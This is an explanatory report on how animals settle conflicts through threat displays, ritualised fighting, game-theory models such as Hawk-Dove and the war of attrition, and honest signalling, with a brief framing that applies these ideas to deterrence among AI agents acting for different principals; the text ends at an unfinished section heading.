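# Threat displays in animal conflict and signalling-based deterrence among AI agents

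## What did ethologists find about how animals settle conflicts?

A threat display is a signal that makes an animal's rival more likely to withdraw from a dispute, without injuring it. Examples include roaring, raising the hackles and marching stiffly alongside an opponent. Ethologists, the biologists who study animal behaviour, have described such displays in disputes over mates, territory, food and rank, and found that many of these disputes end before either side seriously harms the other. A similar problem now arises among AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by taking actions such as running code or sending messages. Agents working for different people can have incompatible goals. This report is about whether they could deter one another by signalling strength or determination, which depends partly on how far the finding holds for animals themselves.

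### A contest between red deer

The standard example comes from the Scottish island of Rum, where the zoologist Tim Clutton-Brock and a small team followed individually recognisable red deer. During the autumn mating season, or rut, a stag tries to hold a group of females against other stags. *Red Deer Breeding Biology*, a page on the natural-history site Wildlife Online that draws on the Rum research, describes how these contests escalate. When a rival comes close, the two stags roar back and forth. This can go on for an hour or more, with the rate rising to three or more roars a minute, and many challengers leave at this point. If the roars match and neither stag gives way, they begin a parallel walk, strutting side by side a couple of metres apart for anything from a few seconds to several minutes and stopping now and then to thrash the vegetation with their antlers. The walk gives each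 a good view of the other's size and condition. If both stay, they lock antlers and shove, each trying to push the other off balance or wound him. The loser runs away, but the winner sometimes chases him and tries to stab his flanks or rump, so a stag can still be injured after giving up.

Roaring contests settle about half of the disputes. This is the usual figure, which Zhang (2018) gives in *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function* and credits to a 1979 study of roaring by Clutton-Brock and Steve Albon. Some of the remaining pairs separate during the parallel walk, so fewer than half of the disputes should lead to a fight with antlers.

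The injury figure is better supported. Clutton-Brock, Albon and colleagues (1979), in *The logical stag*, reported that up to 6% of rutting stags suffer a permanent injury each year. Later writers often repeat this maximum as an average. Clutton-Brock (1982), in *The Functions of Antlers*, adds that about 25% of the stags show some damage after each rut, including broken antlers.

A rutting stag on Rum fights about five times a season, according to Wildlife Online, so an annual permanent injury rate of 5 or 6% means a roughly 1% risk per fight. That is low for animals that weigh about 150 kilograms and carry pointed antlers. But a stag ruts for several years, and at 6% a year the risk adds up to about 27% over five seasons. Wildlife Online puts the chance of maiming over a typical rutting life at 30%.

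In an interview with Sridhar, *Revisiting Clutton-Brock and Albon 1979* (2020), Clutton-Brock recalled that the stags fought quite frequently and that the fights were dangerous and occasionally fatal. That danger was why he and Albon studied roaring. A stag gains by finding out before a fight whether he would lose, and they wanted to know whether roaring let him do so. They watched four ruts and played recorded roars to stags through heavy loudspeakers, because the deer responded poorly to tinny sound. They concluded that stags use roaring to judge each other when no difference in size is obvious, and that the roars are informative because a weak or exhausted stag cannot keep them up.

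Clutton-Brock and colleagues found that stags fight most often and most intensely where they have the most to gain, and tend to avoid opponents they are unlikely to beat.

### Ritualisation and the good of the species

Ethologists had an account of how such performances originate well before anyone counted injuries on Rum. The British biologist Julian Huxley, who published a study of courtship in great crested grebes in 1914, noticed that the birds' movements had become formal and repetitive and no longer had any practical use. He called the process ritualisation. A behaviour is ritualised when evolution has made it stereotyped and conspicuous so that it works as a signal. Biologists also apply the word to fights in which the contestants keep to moves that seldom cause injury.

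The Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen studied the behaviours from which threat displays evolved. He argued that some displays began as intention movements, the incomplete first stages of an action, such as lowering the head before a charge. Others began as displacement activities, acts out of place in the situation that an animal performs when it is torn between attacking and fleeing. In Tinbergen's example, a male stickleback facing a neighbour at the edge of its territory stands on its head and seems to dig in the sand, as if building a nest. Rivals that reacted to these early signs of attack could get away in time, and evolution then exaggerated the signs. The Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz extended the idea to combat itself. In *On Aggression*, he argued that ritualisation had turned many fights within a species into something like a tournament with rules, and that heavily armed animals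 had evolved inhibitions against killing their own kind.

However, a feature that looks like a display may not have evolved as one. Stags present their antlers to rivals, and several biologists had concluded that antlers exist partly to advertise strength. Clutton-Brock reviewed the evidence and found it weak. Threats often contain the beginnings of an attack, so a threatening stag will show his weapons. Antler size is correlated with rank in some samples, but heavier stags have heavier antlers, and no study had separated the effect of antler size from that of body weight. On Rum, stags did not consistently avoid opponents with larger antlers. A stag's fighting condition also declines during the rut. His roaring and parallel walking change as he tires, but his antlers stay the same size, so a rival who judged him by his antlers would often be wrong.

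In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) showed that this restraint can benefit the individual animal. For decades the usual explanation had been that it benefited the species, a view they trace to Huxley, among others. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, quotes Huxley's claim that dangerous weapons are rarely used because "it would militate against the survival of the species". The explanation was appealing because a male snake that wrestles a rival without biting, or a buck that doesn't strike when its opponent turns a bare flank, appears to give up a victory for no individual benefit. But natural selection works mostly through differences between individuals, so a benefit to the species would not seem to explain why bucks that strike don't leave more offspring than bucks that hold back.

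### Displays and tournaments

Maynard Smith distinguished two quite different kinds of ritualised fighting. In one, the tournament, the contestants make physical contact. Two male deer, for example, interlock antlers and push. The form of the antlers and the manner of fighting make serious injury unlikely, and the larger, stronger and healthier animal wins. This result is easy to explain because the contest is a real trial of strength under restrictive rules.

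In what Maynard Smith called a display, the animals make no contact, or none that settles the contest, and the performance reveals little or nothing about who would win a serious fight. The animal that keeps going longer wins. A large body helps in every tournament but is a disadvantage elsewhere, for instance when the animal must escape a predator. Persistence, by contrast, takes time and energy during the contest, and takes the same amount from winner and loser because both stop at the same moment. An animal can also change how long it persists from one day to the next, but not its size.

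Roaring fits neither description well. The stags do not touch, but according to the evidence from Rum, each learns something about his chances in a fight. Maynard Smith knew of such cases. He cites Geoff Parker's work on ritualised contests that do predict the result of escalation in a footnote, and concedes that the distinction may be less clear in real contests. This report uses "threat display" for both informative signals and displays that only test patience. The difference still matters, because a rival has reason to believe an informative signal, while a test of patience only gives it reason to try to outlast its opponent.

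### Do most conflicts end without injury?

Maynard Smith and Price opened by claiming that conflicts within a species are usually a "limited war" that seldom seriously injures either side. They supported this with examples rather than counts: some snakes wrestle, male Arabian oryx have to kneel to fight each other because their long horns point backward, and mule deer bucks crash antlers "furiously but harmlessly".

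Mule deer turned out to be a poor example of harmless fighting. In 1974 the zoologist Valerius Geist reported that 19% of 21 mature bucks observed over a single season had been wounded, and a later examination of tanned hides suggested that the true share was higher. Clutton-Brock cites this result along with similar findings from other species. In an expanding population of moose in Poland, rutting fights killed an average of 4% of the bulls each year. In two samples of Russian red deer, the rut accounted for 13% and 29% of all deaths among adult males. In Newfoundland caribou, by one estimate, the rut was the most common cause of death in adult males.

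These figures don't quite refute the claim that most conflicts end without injury, because they are shares of animals or of deaths, and the claim is about disputes. Geist calculated that if 4% of bull moose die fighting each year and survivors rut for ten years, more than 30% will eventually die that way. The same bulls might still settle the great majority of their disputes without injury.

Counts of actual disputes are harder to find, and the better ones come from deer. Fričová, Bartoš and colleagues (2007), in *Females presence and males agonistic encounters in fallow deer*, found fighting in 39.5% of encounters between bucks, so about three in five ended without it. *Estimation of the Probability of Fighting in Fallow Deer* covers 205 encounters over four seasons. Non-contact display occurred in 83% of them, and where it did, one buck usually left after the calling or the parallel walk.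 The 83% includes every encounter that contained a display, whether or not the display resolved it. Another study of the species, *Is the parallel walk between competing male fallow deer, Dama dama*, found that the walk was strongly associated with fighting. These findings may be compatible if calling has already separated the unequal pairs, so that the bucks that go on to walk side by side are the ones most likely to fight anyway.

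Young domestic pigs break the pattern in another way. In *Sexual dimorphism in ritualized agonistic behaviour, fighting ability and contest costs*, Camerlink, Farish and colleagues (2022) staged contests between unfamiliar pigs. Of the contests between two males, 81% escalated to a fight, even though males displayed for longer than females before attacking. Across all pairings, the rate fell from 77% at eight weeks of age to 37% at thirteen weeks. The researchers suggest that pigs need experience of fighting before they can judge an opponent. If so, display does little to help an inexperienced pig avoid a fight.

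In the experiments behind *Allometry and Fighting Behaviour of a Dimorphic Stag Beetle Cyclommatus mniszechi*, 52 of 55 contests involved pushing, biting or worse, yet the observers found no visible injury on any male. Cows in the Italian Alps come closer to the textbook pattern of settling conflicts without a fight. Farmers there breed them partly for fighting ability and match them in public contests. *Genetic correlations of direct and indirect genetic components of social dominance* reports that most of these contests end without contact or after a brief touch, but it gives no count.

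How violent animal conflicts appear depends on what the observer counts. The Rocky Mountain Elk Foundation, an American conservation group, estimates that the average bull elk has 30 to 50 puncture wounds after the rut. Most of those bulls may have escaped permanent injury, so counting only permanent injuries could make the rut look much safer than counting every wound. Elk also spar outside the rut, in friendly bouts without winners or losers, and including these bouts would make the species look far more peaceful. Field counts miss wounds hidden under fur and rivals that saw a larger animal from a distance and never approached. Laboratory contests often pair animals of equal size, which have the least to learn from a display and the most reason to fight.

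The claim that most disputes end without serious injury is reasonable for the deer that researchers have watched closely, though it doesn't mean that fighting is rare or that an animal that fights throughout its life is safe. Applying the claim to animals in general means extrapolating from examples, because there seems to be no census of contests across species. Biologists have compared lethal violence in more than a thousand mammal species, but they measured it as a percentage of all deaths and included infanticide, so their figures don't show how many disputes ended in a display.

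### Strength, resolve and deterrence

A contestant's fighting ability, which biologists call resource-holding potential, is how likely it is to win an all-out fight. Researchers often use body weight to estimate it, but this can be misleading. When Camerlink and colleagues staged contests between male and female pigs, the males won 79% of the time, and relative weight did not predict the winner.

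Resolve is how much loss or risk a contestant will accept before giving way. It can differ from strength, so a weaker stag with a harem to lose may stay in a contest that a powerful stag with little at stake would leave. Escalation is a move from display to a more dangerous form of conflict, as when the stags stop walking and lock antlers.

Deterrence means stopping another party from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. A stag can deter a challenger by roaring, but he can also deter rivals just by having antlers. Clutton-Brock notes that when experimenters removed large parts of a stag's antlers, other stags became more likely to challenge him. Rivals may pay little attention to whether a stag's antlers are larger than their own, but they do notice when large parts are missing.

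Among AI agents, a contestant is an agent acting for a principal, the person or organisation it works for. The contested resource might be computing time, a contract, or control of a shared file. A display is a message or demonstration that does no damage itself but makes the other agent more likely to give way. An injury is lasting damage to the agent's ability to do its task or to its principal's interests, such as destroyed data, revoked access or lost money. An agent retreats when it drops its claim but can still pursue other work.

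## Why does an animal that could injure its rival hold back, and when does it not?

Whether attacking benefits an animal depends on how its rivals respond. An attacker wins prizes without a fight if its rivals run away, but soon gets hurt if they fight back. Game theory is the mathematics of situations like this, where the best choice depends on what others choose. Economists developed it for people who reason about each other. Maynard Smith wanted to use it for animals, but in an interview for Web of Stories he described a typical animal as "probably as thick as two planks". He therefore replaced reasoning with natural selection. An evolutionarily stable strategy is a way of behaving that, once common in a population, no rare alternative can displace.

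### The Hawk-Dove game

Maynard Smith devised the simplest model of restraint during the Vietnam War, when "hawks" and "doves" were popular terms. Two equally strong animals compete for a prize. A Hawk attacks and keeps fighting until its opponent retreats or one of them is injured. A Dove displays, and retreats if its opponent attacks. Winning the prize raises an animal's expected number of offspring by V, and an injury lowers it by C.

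When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning V or losing C, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. A Hawk that meets a Dove wins V, and the Dove gets nothing but leaves unhurt. Two Doves display until one gives up, and each wins half the time.

| Average payoff to | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| a Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| a Dove | 0 | V/2 |

Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, worked out what follows. If the prize is worth more than an injury costs, a Hawk does better than a Dove against either opponent, and every animal ends up fighting. If an injury costs more, neither type can take over completely. A lone Hawk among Doves gets V from every meeting while the Doves average V/2, so Hawks spread. A lone Dove among Hawks gets 0 while the Hawks average less than 0, so Doves spread. The population settles where the two do equally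 well. If p is the share of Hawks, that happens when

p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V = (1 − p)V/2,

which simplifies to p = V/C. With more Hawks than this, they meet each other too often and lose ground. With fewer, they gain. The result is the same if all the animals are alike and each attacks with probability V/C.

Suppose V is 40 and C is 100. The stable share of Hawks is then 40%. A Hawk loses 30 on average against another Hawk and gains 40 against a Dove, so its average payoff is 0.4 × (−30) + 0.6 × 40 = 12. A Dove gets nothing against a Hawk and 20 on average against another Dove, so its average payoff is also 12. A fight needs two Hawks, so 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of meetings escalate.

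In a population of Doves alone, every animal would average 20 points per meeting. Fights therefore lower each animal's average by 8 points, and no individual can recover this loss by behaving differently. More dangerous weapons reduce the loss, because fights become rarer faster than they become more harmful. If C rises to 400, Hawks fall to 10% of the population, only 1% of meetings escalate, and the average payoff rises to 18.

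Individual selection can produce considerable restraint, but in the Hawk-Dove game it never eliminates attacks. Doves can only retreat from a Hawk, which allows Hawks to persist.

### Retaliation

The main argument of Maynard Smith and Price's 1973 article concerned animals that display first and fight back if attacked. Textbooks often present Hawk-Dove as the article's model, but Leimar and McNamara (2023) point out in *Game theory in biology*, a review of the field's first fifty years, that it was not.

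This idea came from George Price, an American who was not primarily a biologist and who had a contract to write a book on the Cold War but never finished it. Leimar and McNamara think he took the idea from social scientists such as Thomas Schelling, who had argued that the threat of retaliation could stop two hostile states from starting a war. If so, biologists borrowed part of their explanation of animal restraint from the theory of nuclear deterrence. Price sent *Nature* a long manuscript on antlers, which Maynard Smith reviewed. According to Sigmund (2005), in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*, Maynard Smith liked the argument but thought the paper far too long for the journal. He then worked out the formal theory himself, discovered that Price had never published the idea, and proposed a joint article.

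They tested the idea with a computer simulation. Two equally good fighters take turns. On each turn an animal can make a conventional move, such as wrestling or displaying, make a dangerous move, or retreat. Each dangerous move has a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which then retreats. Maynard Smith and Price programmed five strategies:

- A Mouse makes only conventional moves and retreats as soon as its opponent makes a dangerous one.
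- A Hawk makes only dangerous moves until it is seriously injured or its opponent leaves.
- A Bully attacks an opponent that keeps to conventional moves. If the opponent attacks, it reverts to conventional moves, and it retreats at the second attack.
- A Retaliator makes conventional moves but answers every attack with an attack.
- A Prober-Retaliator does the same, except that on 5% of its peaceful turns it tries an unprovoked attack. It continues if the opponent does not hit back and stops if it does.

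Winning was worth 60 points and a serious injury cost 100. Each dangerous move that did no serious damage still cost its victim 2 points for a scratch, and uninjured animals earned up to 20 points for the time they saved in a short contest. The computer ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings, with these average payoffs:

| Opponent | Mouse's payoff | Hawk's payoff | Bully's payoff | Retaliator's payoff | Prober-Retaliator's payoff |
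|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
| Hawk | 19.5 | −19.5 | 4.9 | −22.3 | −20.1 |
| Bully | 19.5 | 74.6 | 41.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | −18.1 | 11.9 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 17.2 | −18.9 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 21.9 |

Each row shows the average payoffs of the five strategies in a population made up almost entirely of one of them. Among Hawks, a Hawk averages −19.5 and a Mouse 19.5, so a population of Hawks is not stable. Among Retaliators, a Hawk averages −18.1, because nearly every opponent fights back and the Hawk loses more from each defeat than it gains from each victory. The Retaliators average 29.0 because they nearly always meet each other, and neither escalates.

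A Retaliator averages −22.3 against a Hawk and would do far better to run away like a Mouse. The strategy still survives because retaliation keeps Hawks so rare that a Retaliator almost never has to fight one.

A Mouse also averages 29.0 among Retaliators. Neither type starts a fight, so a Retaliator never discovers that a Mouse would not fight back. An animal has to probe to find this out, and Maynard Smith and Price calculated that Prober-Retaliators would replace Retaliators as the main type once more than 7% of the population were Mice. They added that a real population always contains some animals that behave like Mice because they are young, old or sick.

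### How secure is a peace based on retaliation?

Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator evolutionarily stable, but it narrowly fails the formal definition in their own article. When a newcomer scores as well against the common type as the common type does against itself, the definition requires the common type to score higher against the newcomer than newcomers score against each other. Retaliators and Mice both score 29.0 against Mice, so selection would not remove the Mice.

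Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981), in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, reanalysed a simplified version of the game with equations for how the share of each strategy changes over time. They found that the number of Mice can drift upwards by chance until more aggressive types can invade. The population may then return to Retaliators, and the cycle can repeat. With the 1973 payoffs, Prober-Retaliators can invade when Mice reach 7% of a population of Mice and Retaliators, Bullies when they reach 25%, and Hawks when they reach 48%. Selection therefore does not maintain the willingness to fight back during a long peace, even though the peace depends on it.

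The five strategies also have a second stable outcome, which Gale and Eaves pointed out in 1975 and Maynard Smith and Parker accepted. With the 1973 payoffs, it is a population of about 58% Hawks and 42% Bullies, each averaging about 20 points. A third of all meetings are between two Hawks. A Retaliator in this population would average only 11 points, because it fights every Hawk it meets, so retaliation cannot spread when it is rare.

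The starting mix matters in a smaller version of the game too. Jones (2008), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, simulated populations of Hawks, Doves and Retaliators. Starting with equal numbers of all three led to two-thirds Doves and one-third Hawks, with no Retaliators left. A different starting mix led to 69% Retaliators and 31% Doves, with no Hawks. The simulation therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one first drawn from it. Retaliation can preserve restraint where restraint is already common, but it won't necessarily produce it.

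Maynard Smith and Price described changes that would reverse their result. One was to raise the chance of serious injury from 10% to 90% per dangerous move. Retaliation deters only if the victim of a first strike can usually still hit back. When two animals alternate blows, the one that strikes first wins 53% of the time if the chance of injury is 10%, and 91% if it is 90%. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that such weapons would favour pre-emptive attack and make Hawk stable. Hawk's stability seems to need a further assumption, because their program let a Mouse leave before the first blow could injure it, and such a Mouse would still outscore the Hawks in a population of Hawks. A real animal might not escape so easily from a weapon that nearly always disables its target.

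They also considered giving retreat the same penalty as injury. An animal that loses 100 points whether it leaves unhurt or gets injured has nothing to lose by fighting on, so Hawk becomes the best strategy. This would apply to an animal that fights only once in its life and must win to breed. A penalty of 500 for injury, with still no penalty for retreat, would represent a long-lived species with many chances to mate and would favour even more caution than the original figures.

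The last condition in their model is that displays can settle disputes at a distance only if an animal that ignores them risks an attack. Cattle, for example, have dangerous horns and charge clumsily, so they have no safe way to fight and instead stamp, paw and bellow. If ignoring displays were always safe, a mutant that never gave way would win every dispute without injury, and its descendants would take over.

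### The war of attrition

Retaliation explains why two animals might not attack each other, but not which of them gets the prize. When a display reveals nothing about strength, the animal that stays longer wins, in a contest biologists call a war of attrition.

Each contestant has a limit on the time and energy it will spend. The contest ends when the animal with the lower limit reaches it, so both spend that amount and the other takes the prize. Suppose again that the prize is worth 40. If every animal had a limit of 10, one with a limit of 11 would win every time. If every animal had a limit of 25, they would average 20 − 25 = −5, and one that left at once would do better with 0. Maynard Smith showed that the same reasoning rules out every fixed limit, so in any stable population the animals' limits must be unpredictable.

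The pattern of unpredictability follows from a balance. Staying a little longer costs a small amount, which can be written dx. It gains V if the rival happens to leave during that interval. For staying and leaving to be equally good, the rival's chance of leaving must be dx/V, and it must stay the same however long the contest has lasted. A constant chance of leaving produces an exponential distribution of limits:

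p(x) = (1/V)e^(−x/V).

With a prize worth 40, half the animals give up before they have lost 28, but 37% would accept losing more than the prize is worth and 14% would accept losing more than twice as much. An animal that has already lost 40 cannot get it back by leaving, so it faces the same decision as at the start. On average, each side loses 20 in a contest, which cancels the average gain of 20 from an even chance of winning 40.

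Animals whose average gain is zero need not starve. Maynard Smith explained that V measures the difference between winning and losing, and a bird that loses one territory may still breed in a poorer one. But the population would be much better off if every contest ended after a very short random time. Grafen (1987) made this a general criticism in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*. Simple game-theory models predict far more wasteful conflict than would be best for the population, so whether they explain restraint depends on what one expected beforehand.

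Maynard Smith also used the model to predict that animals would display at constant intensity until they gave up, because an animal whose display weakened before it left would give its rival a reason to hold on. He found some support in an earlier study of Siamese fighting fish, in which contests varied greatly in length and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until close to the end.

Maynard Smith and Parker analysed an intermediate case in which each animal chooses how far to escalate, and each further step makes an injury more likely. The worse an injury is relative to the value of the prize, the less risk the animals accept. With the prize valued at V = 40 and an injury at C = 100, their formula implies that an animal will on average run a 29% risk of serious injury before giving way, and that someone gets hurt in 40% of contests. In the Hawk-Dove game, the same values produce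 an injury in 16% of meetings. A clear line between display and fighting may therefore prevent injuries that gradual escalation would not. Such a line may also evolve more easily, since Maynard Smith and Price suggested that it is genetically simpler for a snake never to use its fangs in a fight than to use them only up to a certain intensity.

Animals could avoid nearly all these losses by settling the contest arbitrarily. Any difference that both can recognise will do, such as which of them arrived first. If owners always persist and latecomers always leave, a latecomer that stays faces a rival prepared to lose more than the prize is worth. The rule is then stable even if owners are no stronger. Mathematically, the opposite rule, under which latecomers always win, is just as stable.

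The best-known test involved speckled wood butterflies, whose males wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. An experimenter netted the owner of a patch and released it once another male had settled there, and the new owner won every time. Later work did not confirm this result, Leimar and McNamara report. Owners that left on their own and came back to find a rival usually retook the patch. Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners in general probably win because they fight better or value the place more.

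### Fights to the death

In Leimar and McNamara's view, whether a species fights dangerously depends on how much future breeding an animal would risk, not on the threat of retaliation. A red deer stag that walks away from a stronger opponent may win females from a weaker one later, so an injury could deprive him of several years of breeding. An animal with no later chance to breed doesn't face that loss.

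Magnus Enquist and Leimar turned this into a condition in 1990. Cronin and Monnin (2010), in *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives*, state it as

V₀/V < 1 − r,

where V is the value of the present contest, V₀ is the value of everything the animal could expect afterwards, and r is how closely the contestants are related. Fatal fighting can evolve when the inequality holds. For unrelated animals r is 0, so the contest has to be worth more than the rest of the animal's life. For relatives it has to be worth more still, because killing a relative destroys some of the killer's own genes.

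Newly emerged honeybee queens fight until one is dead, even though they are likely to be related, because at most one of them can inherit the colony. Male bowl and doily spiders fight, sometimes fatally, over the webs of females that are hard to find. Wingless male fig wasps compete for the females that hatch inside the same fig, and a comparison across species found worse injuries where fewer females emerged.

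In *Fighting strategies in two species of fig wasp* (2008), Moore, Obbard and colleagues cut open figs and watched the males under a microscope. In one *Sycoscapter* species, fights lasted 27 seconds on average and injured 13 of 18 losers but no winners. The males did not assess each other before or during a fight. This fits Enquist and Leimar's prediction that assessment should disappear when the prize is valuable enough.

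Males in the second species, from the genus *Philotrypesis*, seem to assess their opponents for a different purpose. Only 6 of their 36 fights concerned an identifiable chance to mate, and the opponents were less evenly matched than pairs drawn at random. Moore and colleagues infer that males attack weaker rivals to remove them from the competition. A visible difference in strength therefore seems to provoke fights in this species, whereas it usually prevents them in the deer.

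Weapons differ in the same way. According to Leimar and McNamara, many animal weapons began as short, sharp structures that did a lot of damage and later evolved into large, elaborate ones that rivals use for display and trials of strength. The stings of honeybee queens and the jaws of male fig wasps did not change in this way and remain efficient tools for killing.

A contest can also meet the condition for fatal fighting and still end without a fight. When a colony of the ant *Aphaenogaster senilis* loses its queen, it raises a few full sisters as replacements, and only one can survive. The second-born queen has almost no other chance to breed, yet she doesn't fight, and the workers eventually kill her. In one experiment, the younger queens held back even after researchers removed one of the elder queen's mandibles so that she could not bite properly.

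Cronin and Monnin explain this by the risk that a fight would kill both queens. If the younger queen gives way, her sister still passes on many of the same genes, but if both die, neither passes on any. For equally strong queens, their model favours giving way when the chance of both dying exceeds (1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the queens' relatedness. Full sisters in these ants have an r of 0.75, so the threshold is one in seven. Cronin and Monnin note that workers may also influence the outcome, because they control how much food a larva gets. Founding queens of the black garden ant, which are usually unrelated, do fight.

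### The desperado effect

Widespread restraint can also give animals a reason to fight. In most of the models above, V and C are fixed, but Grafen pointed out that they depend on how the rest of the population behaves. If animals need a territory to breed, territories last a long time, few are vacant, and every intruder gives way to the owner, then an owner can expect to keep its territory for years. This raises V, the value of winning one. An intruder that always gives way will probably never breed, so it has less to lose by dying in a fight, which lowers C. If waiting gives it a 2% chance of breeding and attacking gives it a 10% chance of taking the territory, it should attack even if defeat means death.

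Grafen called this the desperado effect. It can occur whenever a rule makes some animals lose every dispute for life. A rule based on adult size can do this to the smallest animals. A rule that favours older animals does not, because a young animal that gives way can expect its turn later and would risk that future by fighting. The butterflies also avoid the effect, because their patches of sunlight disappear within hours and new ones keep appearing, so a male without one has good reason to wait.

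The effect limits what even a truthful threat display can achieve. An owner may convince an intruder that it would very probably lose a fight, but an intruder with no other prospects will fight anyway, because a small chance is better than none. Grafen concluded that owners of long-term territories have to fight for them, and that rules such as respect for ownership can settle only disputes that don't matter much to the animals. For instance, a male lion may leave a rival with a receptive female because she is only one of many he could mate with.

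Counts of peaceful disputes can understate the importance of fighting. An animal looking for a territory may approach many owners to find out which is weakest, retreat from nearly all of them, and then fight one in earnest. An observer would accurately record many disputes that ended without injury, but the one serious fight would have decided who held the territory.

### Bystanders

Other animals often watch a contest. A bystander can then avoid challenging a stranger it has seen win and more readily challenge one it has seen lose. This ought to reduce fighting, since bystanders learn which rivals to avoid without getting hurt.

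Rufus Johnstone added such eavesdroppers to the Hawk-Dove game and found that they make escalated fights more frequent overall. An animal that wins in front of an audience gets its way in later encounters too, so winning is worth more and all the animals have a stronger reason to attack. This causes more fights than eavesdroppers prevent by avoiding some dangerous opponents.

*Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* extends the model to relatives. Attacks and escalated fights were again generally more common when eavesdroppers were present. Among distant relatives, there were fewer escalated fights than the number of aggressive animals would suggest, because eavesdroppers avoided those animals. Among close relatives, only Doves remained and fighting stopped. Both models are theoretical, so they show that information about past fights can increase fighting,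 but not how often it does so in nature.

### Threats that are never carried out

Animals that fight back only when attacked never need to do so among their own kind, because none of them attacks first. Cant and Young (2013), in *Resolving social conflict among females without overt aggression*, describe a similar arrangement between dominant and subordinate animals in social groups. The subordinate moves first and claims some share of food or breeding. If the claim exceeds a threshold, the dominant attacks the subordinate, evicts it or kills its young. A subordinate that knows the threshold will claim up to that point and no further, so the punishment never happens.

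Punishing usually harms the dominant too, so the threat works only if the dominant would have reason to carry it out. Cant and Young give three possible reasons. The subordinate's excessive claim may harm the dominant more than punishing it would. Punishing once may teach the subordinate to hold back later. Or eviction may let the dominant replace the subordinate with a less demanding companion.

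Some coral-dwelling fish seem to live under such a threat. They form a queue by size, and a fish that grows too close to the size of the one above it risks eviction from the group. Experiments show that subordinates stop growing before they reach that point, and evictions are extremely rare. The threat fails in banded mongooses. Dominant females evict groups of subordinates and single out the pregnant ones, but subordinates still breed, and evictions are common and conspicuous.

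Cant and Young suggest that a threat loses its effect when animals are unsure where the threshold for punishment lies. A subordinate will test the threshold if a mistake would do it little harm. A worker wasp loses little when others destroy one of her eggs, so some workers keep laying even when nearly all the eggs will be destroyed. A mammal that loses a newborn has already gone through pregnancy, so she has much more reason to be cautious. The dominant could signal the threshold with a display, but it would gain by exaggerating its readiness to punish, so something would have to prevent that exaggeration.

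An animal may also hold back because it could harm the wrong target. In one model, two females share a nest, and the dominant may kill one of the offspring but might kill her own by mistake. If she can barely tell the young apart, she doesn't take the risk and the subordinate breeds safely, whereas if she can tell them apart reliably, the subordinate doesn't breed at all. She kills only when her recognition is between these extremes, good enough for her to act but not good enough to deter the subordinate from breeding. In larger groups, a punisher may also hit the wrong animal, which gives every member less reason to behave. The fish avoid this because each one only has to watch the fish directly below it.

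An effective threat is hard to detect, because an observer sees only a subordinate that doesn't breed. Cant and Young found little compelling evidence that threats stop subordinates from breeding in most species, since the same behaviour could have other causes. To test for a threat, researchers would have to make a subordinate break the rule and see whether punishment follows. They have done this with fish, but it is difficult and ethically awkward with most birds and mammals.

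## What keeps a threat display honest?

A rival has reason to retreat from a threat display only if strong or determined animals give it more often, or perform it better, than weak or half-hearted ones. But every contestant would gain by bluffing, which means signalling more strength or resolve than it has. If all of them bluffed successfully, the display would carry no information and rivals would stop reacting to it. Biologists have several explanations of why this doesn't happen. Honest signals of strength are easier to explain than honest signals of resolve, because strength depends on the animal's body.

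### Signals that are hard to fake

An index signal is physically linked to the quality it shows, so a weak animal cannot easily fake it. For example, a small toad lacks the anatomy to croak as deeply as a large one. The other common example is the roaring of red deer.

It is harder to say whether a weak stag is unable to roar faster or could do so only with too much harm to his survival and breeding. Nadav Nur and Oren Hasson argued for the second explanation in the 1980s. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, object that this mixes two kinds of explanation. A stag's physical weakness limits what he can do today, while the harm to his survival and breeding explains how selection has shaped the signal. They would treat any index as provisional until someone has demonstrated the physical constraint. The dispute doesn't affect the main finding that displays such as roaring give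 reliable information about size or strength, which Leimar and McNamara regard as well established.

### The handicap principle

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, the idea that a signal can be reliable because it burdens the signaller. He was mainly concerned with ornaments such as the peacock's plumage, and argued that a male that survives with such a burden has shown that he can bear it. He later applied the same reasoning to males that intimidate rivals and to signals in general. Critics rejected the principle, and in 1977 he published a letter containing what Penn and Számadó consider a different and better idea. In it he proposed that males adjust their displays to their condition, and that a display of a given size is less of a burden to a male in good condition than to one in poor condition.

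The economist Michael Spence had already made a similar argument about job applicants. Employers can't see an applicant's ability, but they can see a degree. If studying takes able people less time and effort, employers can use degrees to identify them, even if students learn nothing useful.

Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, turned Zahavi's idea into a mathematical model. A male of quality q chooses a level of advertising, a. Females cannot observe q, so they infer a perceived quality, p, from his advertising. His fitness, w(a, p, q), falls as he advertises more and rises as females think better of him. Better males will advertise more if the ratio

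(∂w/∂a) / (∂w/∂p)

increases with q. The top of this ratio is negative because advertising is costly. The condition therefore means that the cost of a little more advertising, relative to the benefit of a slightly better reputation, must shrink as quality rises. For a threat display, this means that a given signal must cost a weak sender more, or gain it less, than a strong one.

In a simple case of Grafen's example, a male of quality q who displays at level a, where a is at least 1, survives with probability q^a, and his number of mates is proportional to his perceived quality. Suppose that one male has a quality of 0.8 and another 0.4, and that raising a from 1 to 2 would double the number of mates for either. Only the better male gains from the larger display. His chance of survival falls from 0.8 to 0.64, but with twice the mates his fitness rises from 0.8 to 1.28. The worse male's chance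 of survival falls from 0.4 to 0.16, so his fitness drops from 0.4 to 0.32 even though he has deceived the females.

Grafen also argued the converse, that stable signals must be costly. Receivers would ignore an unreliable signal, and every male would advertise more if doing so cost nothing. If better males advertise more than worse ones, and each advertises at the level that is best for him, then a further increase must cost the worse males more. He concluded that stable persuasion "necessitates honesty, which necessitates waste".

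### Does honesty require waste?

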